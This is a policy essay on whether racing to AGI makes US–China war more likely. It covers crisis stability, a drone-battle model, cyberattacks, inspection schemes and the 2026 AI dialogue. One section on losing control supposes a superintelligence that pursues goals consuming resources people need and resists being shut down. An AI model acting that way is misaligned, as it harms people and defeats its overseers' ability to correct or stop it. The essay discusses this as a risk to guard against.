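Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues against most opponents of racing in her chapter of the RAND collection. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which everyone expects AGI but nobody knows how close it is. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other from 1945 to 1962, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI development were faster and visible to both the United States and China, they would have less time to misjudge each other.

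She also expects AGI to help prevent wars once it exists. It could forecast how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and governments could compare their forecasts through shared methods without revealing how their systems worked. She suggests tracking computing power and electricity use before then to make progress visible. She asks for only enough openness to let other governments follow what is happening.

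Whether speed reduces the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the annual risk. A 1 per cent annual risk adds up to about 18 per cent over 20 years and 10 per cent over ten. But if halving the time tripled the annual risk to 3 per cent, the ten-year total would be 26 per cent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who contributed another chapter, expects speed to raise the risk, because competition leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security.

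Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Reaching AGI in 15 years instead of 30 would still leave time to agree on inspections, but reaching it in one year instead of two probably wouldn't. Her argument is therefore a poor reason to speed up if AGI is already close.

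Better forecasts would not solve the commitment problem either. If an accurate forecast showed China that the United States could dominate it in two years, China would have more reason to attack. Kreps is right that openness can prevent wars caused by misunderstanding, but preventing a war caused by a real shift in power would also require some protection for China against what the United States could do once it was stronger.

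### Losing control of the AI

A country could avoid war, build superintelligence first and still lose. Rendall and colleagues think the race increases the risk that humans lose control of AI altogether, in which case it wouldn't matter which country had built it. A superintelligence could harm people without any malice if it pursued goals that used up resources they needed and resisted when they tried to shut it down.

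Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though this isn't a prediction of catastrophe. The race seems worth running if AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this would happen only if AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when developers would be most likely to lose control of it.

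Fear that a rival will lose control of its AI could also make war more likely. Suppose that, besides the 30 per cent chance of a decisive victory, the rival has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, which would be as bad as a nuclear war. The expected loss rises from 30 to 80. An attack with a 50 per cent chance of success would then reduce the expected loss by 40 and add 25, so attacking would be better than waiting. But a government that attacked for this reason and then built superintelligence itself would face the same danger from its own AI. Rendall and colleagues think the United States should instead put more effort into AI safety, alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race to superintelligence that China doesn't yet seem determined to run.

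## Whether divided leadership would be stable

If the United States stayed ahead in AI models and China in robots for ten years after the first AGI, neither could expect to dominate the other, so each would have less reason for a preventive attack. But they would still be rivals with very different armed forces, and they could go to war over Taiwan, or by accident, even though neither could win a final victory.

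### Why a divided outcome could be calmer

Leaders are more likely to take desperate risks if they think a contest will soon end with one winner. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin argues that AI has no finish line and compares it to competition between technology platforms, which goes on for years and can have several winners. If he is right, a Chinese government that came second in the race to AGI would still have its factories, customers and another chance the following year.

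Graylin also doubts that armed forces can use a lead in AI quickly. He writes that the US military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for its most sensitive work, and cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a Claude model that was 20 months old. Both periods are longer than the American lead of six to eight months. But a president could skip the approval process in an emergency, so the delay is a weak safeguard.

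Graylin's game theory is less convincing. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Graylin thinks the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, while China hunts hares by putting AI to practical use. But unlike a stag hunter, the United States might be able to succeed alone by building superintelligence itself, which is what China fears. The comparison works better if the stag is a superintelligence that both countries survive, since neither can guarantee that alone.

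A first strike would also gain less if leadership were divided. If the United States bombed Chinese robot factories, it would destroy a source of parts that American companies need and would still face the machines China had already built. Both countries would also have something to trade. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American president can make such an offer more easily if he expects the United States to stay ahead.

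Each country would also have time to adapt. China could get similar AI within months, and the United States could watch by satellite as China built new factories. There wouldn't be enough time if American software became a hundred times better in a few months, but then leadership probably wouldn't stay divided for long.

### Kahl's advice for a long rivalry

Colin Kahl's article in Foreign Affairs criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". He and Jim Mitre describe five AI races and advise competing in all but the one to cut corners on safety. A government that followed this advice would worry less about being first by a month and put more effort into slower work, such as getting approved models to soldiers sooner and persuading other countries to use American chips.

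The other four races make that one harder to avoid. A company under pressure to stay ahead and win foreign customers has a reason to shorten its safety tests. Following Kahl and Mitre's advice therefore probably requires rules that bind every leading American company, and some understanding with China.

In his CNAS study, Jacob Stokes also expects constant tension between rivalry and coordination. He wants policymakers to manage it instead of choosing "either unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation". He would keep American technology out of Chinese AI development while opening diplomatic channels to Beijing that cover AGI. These aims can conflict, as they did in November 2026, when Washington announced its rule on rented chips three days before a summit.

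### A cyberattack against a larger drone force

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. Divided leadership would make such disagreements more likely, because comparing a cyberattack with a drone fleet is much harder than comparing two drone fleets.

Suppose 2,000 American drones face 10,000 Chinese ones, and better AI makes each American drone three times as effective. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of such battles. If A and C are the numbers of American and Chinese drones, and a and c are their effectiveness, then dA/dt = −cC and dC/dt = −aA. The United States wins if aA² is larger than cC². With a = 3 and c = 1, aA² is 12 million and cC² is 100 million, so China would destroy every American drone and lose about 600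 of its own. The two sides would be evenly matched if each American drone were 25 times as effective as a Chinese one.

A cyberattack at the start could reverse this result. The table shows who would win, and how many drones the winner would have left.

| Chinese drones disabled | Only the US has the better AI | Both countries have it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | China, with 4,900 left | China, with 5,700 left |
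| 60% | China, with 2,000 left | China, with 3,500 left |
| 70% | US, with 1,000 left | China, with 2,200 left |
| 80% | US, with 1,600 left | Even |

If American planners expect to disable 80 per cent of the drones and Chinese planners expect to lose 40 per cent, both sides expect to win comfortably. The Americans can't correct the Chinese estimate by explaining how the attack works, because Chinese engineers would then fix the weakness. Although China can display its drones in a parade, it can't prove that its networks are secure.

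Washington could also see waiting as dangerous. If an American attack disabled 70 per cent of the drones, the United States would win the battle while it alone had the better AI, but lose it once China had similar AI. An American government that expected a war anyway might want to fight it in the months before China caught up.

Chinese leaders could work this out too. If they struck first and destroyed half the American drones on the ground, the United States would have to disable 83 per cent of China's drones to win, instead of 65 per cent. So each side would gain by attacking first in a crisis. Divided leadership could therefore lower the stakes of the AI race but make a war over Taiwan harder to avoid.

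The model leaves out ships, missiles and nuclear weapons, and it assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone. If each drone could fight only one opponent at a time, numbers would matter less, and the United States could match China by disabling 40 per cent of its drones. Planners who disagreed about which assumption was more realistic would have another reason to disagree about who would win.

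### Evidence from Ukraine and war games

Cyberattacks have achieved less in Ukraine than many people expected. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Ukrainian forces switched to other links, including Starlink, and held Kyiv. In December 2023 hackers shut down Ukraine's largest mobile operator for days, with no obvious effect on the front.

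Drones have mattered much more. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the London defence institute RUSI, reported in 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment, even though 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive-carrying drones never reached their targets. When jamming improved, both armies began using drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect.

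This suggests that a large drone force can survive a lot of disruption. But Russia's hackers didn't have AGI, and Ukraine often had months to adapt. A cyberattack that disabled 80 per cent of China's drones for two days could matter more if those were the first two days of an invasion. The distances also differ. Soldiers in Ukraine launch most small drones from a few kilometres away, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

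War games provide some evidence about how a war over Taiwan might go. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a Chinese invasion 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). The United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion in most games, but the United States needed far more weapons than it had, despite its better technology. It typically lost two aircraft carriers and used up its best long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week.

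Games can help show how people behave when they believe a cyberattack would work, but not how well it would work, because the designers have to choose that number themselves. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, some of whom had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system. Players with this cyber weapon became overconfident and attacked the other side's nuclear forces more aggressively. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which didn't push players into using nuclear weapons early. A president might be more careful than players who risked nothing, but the result fits the example above, where American confidence in a cyberattack makes war more likely.

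### Racing in both fields

Divided leadership could also lead to two arms races instead of one. The United States would build more drones because it feared China's, and China would build more chips and better models because it feared American cyberattacks. Each country would see the other's attempt to fix a weakness as an attempt to win outright.

Both countries have started doing this. The Pentagon plans to buy hundreds of thousands of cheap drones, and China has state funds for chips. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American military AI and drones. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's armed forces want AI to help them make decisions faster than their enemies.

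These programmes might eventually make the two forces more alike and easier to compare. Until then, each government would keep asking whether its rival was about to lead in both fields, which would bring back much of the fear of a single winner.

### What inspectors could count

Rivals have sometimes agreed to arms limits even though their forces differed. In 1972 the United States accepted 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union kept about 1,600, partly because the United States had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. Congress disliked the unequal numbers and asked for equal limits in future treaties. A deal that limited American data centres in exchange for limits on Chinese drones would be even harder to defend, because nobody knows how to compare the value of the two.

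Chips are probably the easiest thing to count, since only a few factories make the best ones. Each country could declare where its chips were, and inspectors could check a sample. But even a little cheating would matter. If China hid 5 per cent of its estimated 2.6 million H100 equivalents, those 130,000 chips, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could repeat GPT-5's training in about two weeks. In one building, they would draw roughly 180 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from satellites, but if they were spread across 100 buildings, each building would draw less than two megawatts. Each side could also use the other's honest declarations to target its missiles.

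Training runs are harder to check, because the same chips also serve ordinary customers. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally record a kind of fingerprint of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the company's records. Companies would have to reveal some of their data and methods, or trust a secure facility to check them in secret. A limit on training would also weaken with time. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, then after two years a run at the limit would match one that needs nine times as much computing today.

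Inspectors could test finished models instead. American government testers already test Chinese open-weight models without needing Beijing's permission. China can test American models only as ordinary customers can, with the safeguards on, so equal access would require the United States to reveal more. Testers would miss any model a company didn't submit, and a company could submit a weakened version.

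For robots and drones, China would have more to reveal. Inspectors could visit its factories and track deliveries of motors, but they might also learn how Chinese companies keep their costs low. Counting would be hard even if nobody cheated. Research firms already disagree widely about how many humanoids companies have shipped, and drones are smaller and far more numerous. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. If China hid illegal drones in 5 per cent of its warehouses, 18 random visits would have a 60 per cent chance of finding some. If it used only 1 per cent, the chance would be 17 per cent. Even an accurate count would not cover software, and an update can make a drone much more dangerous overnight.

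We think strict limits are unlikely for now, except perhaps on the largest concentrations of chips. Agreements to warn each other about accidents or share testing methods are more realistic, because neither country would have to open up the industry it leads in.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

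The talks restarted when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two governments agreed to begin an official dialogue on AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the agenda might be broader than in 2024 and include the effect of AI on jobs. He suggested discussing chips separately to create a better atmosphere. An analysis from Fudan University instead predicted a practical focus on export controls and rules for AI models, because trade negotiators had taken over the AI talks. It described the use of officials who already met regularly as an advantage.

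Trump and Xi also agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Beijing's phrase is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. An arms-control expert would read it more narrowly, as a promise to avoid first strikes and arms races. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things.

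Asia Times reported that when plans for the dialogue became public in July, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If the Chinese government believed this, it might prefer to wait for better terms.

The US and China held their first AI session in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each use their strengths instead of guarding against each other, Xinhua reported. That sounds almost like an endorsement of divided leadership, but China is still trying to catch up in chips. The governments then announced a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They couldn't agree on a name for the dialogue,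 which Washington called the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for all AI, and Beijing called the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The two governments also disagree about who else should be involved. China's foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

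At the Brookings Institution in October, experts discussed practical steps for the US-China AI dialogue (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). The following month, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reports that the agreement isn't in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government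 has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would check compliance (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

This agreement would be difficult to enforce in the drone battle described above. China could protect its drones from cyberattacks by letting them choose targets without a radio link, but then no human could stop them. Human control therefore favors the country with better hackers, and China would be tempted to abandon it in a war. Even an honest officer might just approve whatever the machine recommended, and an inspector couldn't easily distinguish that from the officer's own judgment.

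Talking to China evidently hasn't changed Trump's view of the race, since he told reporters after the summit that "whoever wins SI wins". He also told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An understanding that depends on two leaders may not survive the first change of government. At the start of December, Trump expected to meet Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on the 14th and 15th.

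### What the incident channel could do

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital, and Beijing initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 40 per cent. Washington would report 90 per cent of accidents quickly, but would also falsely report 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents. A prompt call would then lower Beijing's estimate to 18 per cent, while no call would raise it to 82 per cent. The channel could therefore make a crisis worse if governments used it unreliably.

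The US and China plan to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Before they could use it, both governments would have to make AI companies report serious incidents to them and then agree on which ones to pass on, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo thinks its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, since a full report might reveal a company's methods or a weakness in a government network.

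Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suspects that the September summit achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. He says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. This problem might ease if each government accepted that it would lead in one field and trail in the other, but neither has yet.

### The three outcomes compared

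We think divided leadership would probably be safer than a race that both governments expected one country to win, because each would lose less by coming second. But it would not necessarily be stable, because both might still expect to win a war. The table shows whether each judgement rests on evidence or on argument. All the evidence is indirect, because nobody has built AGI.

| Outcome | Crisis danger | Arms racing | Scope for agreement |
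|---|---|---|---|
| The US wins | High just before and after the breakthrough, when China would fear domination (argument) | Continues unless the lead is decisive, as when the Soviet Union built its own bomb (evidence from one case) | Small beforehand, since Moscow refused nuclear inspections in 1946 (evidence from one case) |
| China wins | High at the same point, and the US has about six times as many nuclear warheads with which to threaten China (argument) | The US would probably rush to catch up, as it did in space after 1957 (evidence from one case) | Small, because Washington would have lost its main bargaining advantage (argument) |
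| Divided leadership | Lower stakes, but both sides may expect to win and gain by attacking first (argument, with some evidence from war games) | Likely in both fields, as current drone and chip programmes suggest (evidence) | Modest, with an incident channel and a spoken agreement on military AI that no crisis has yet tested (evidence) |
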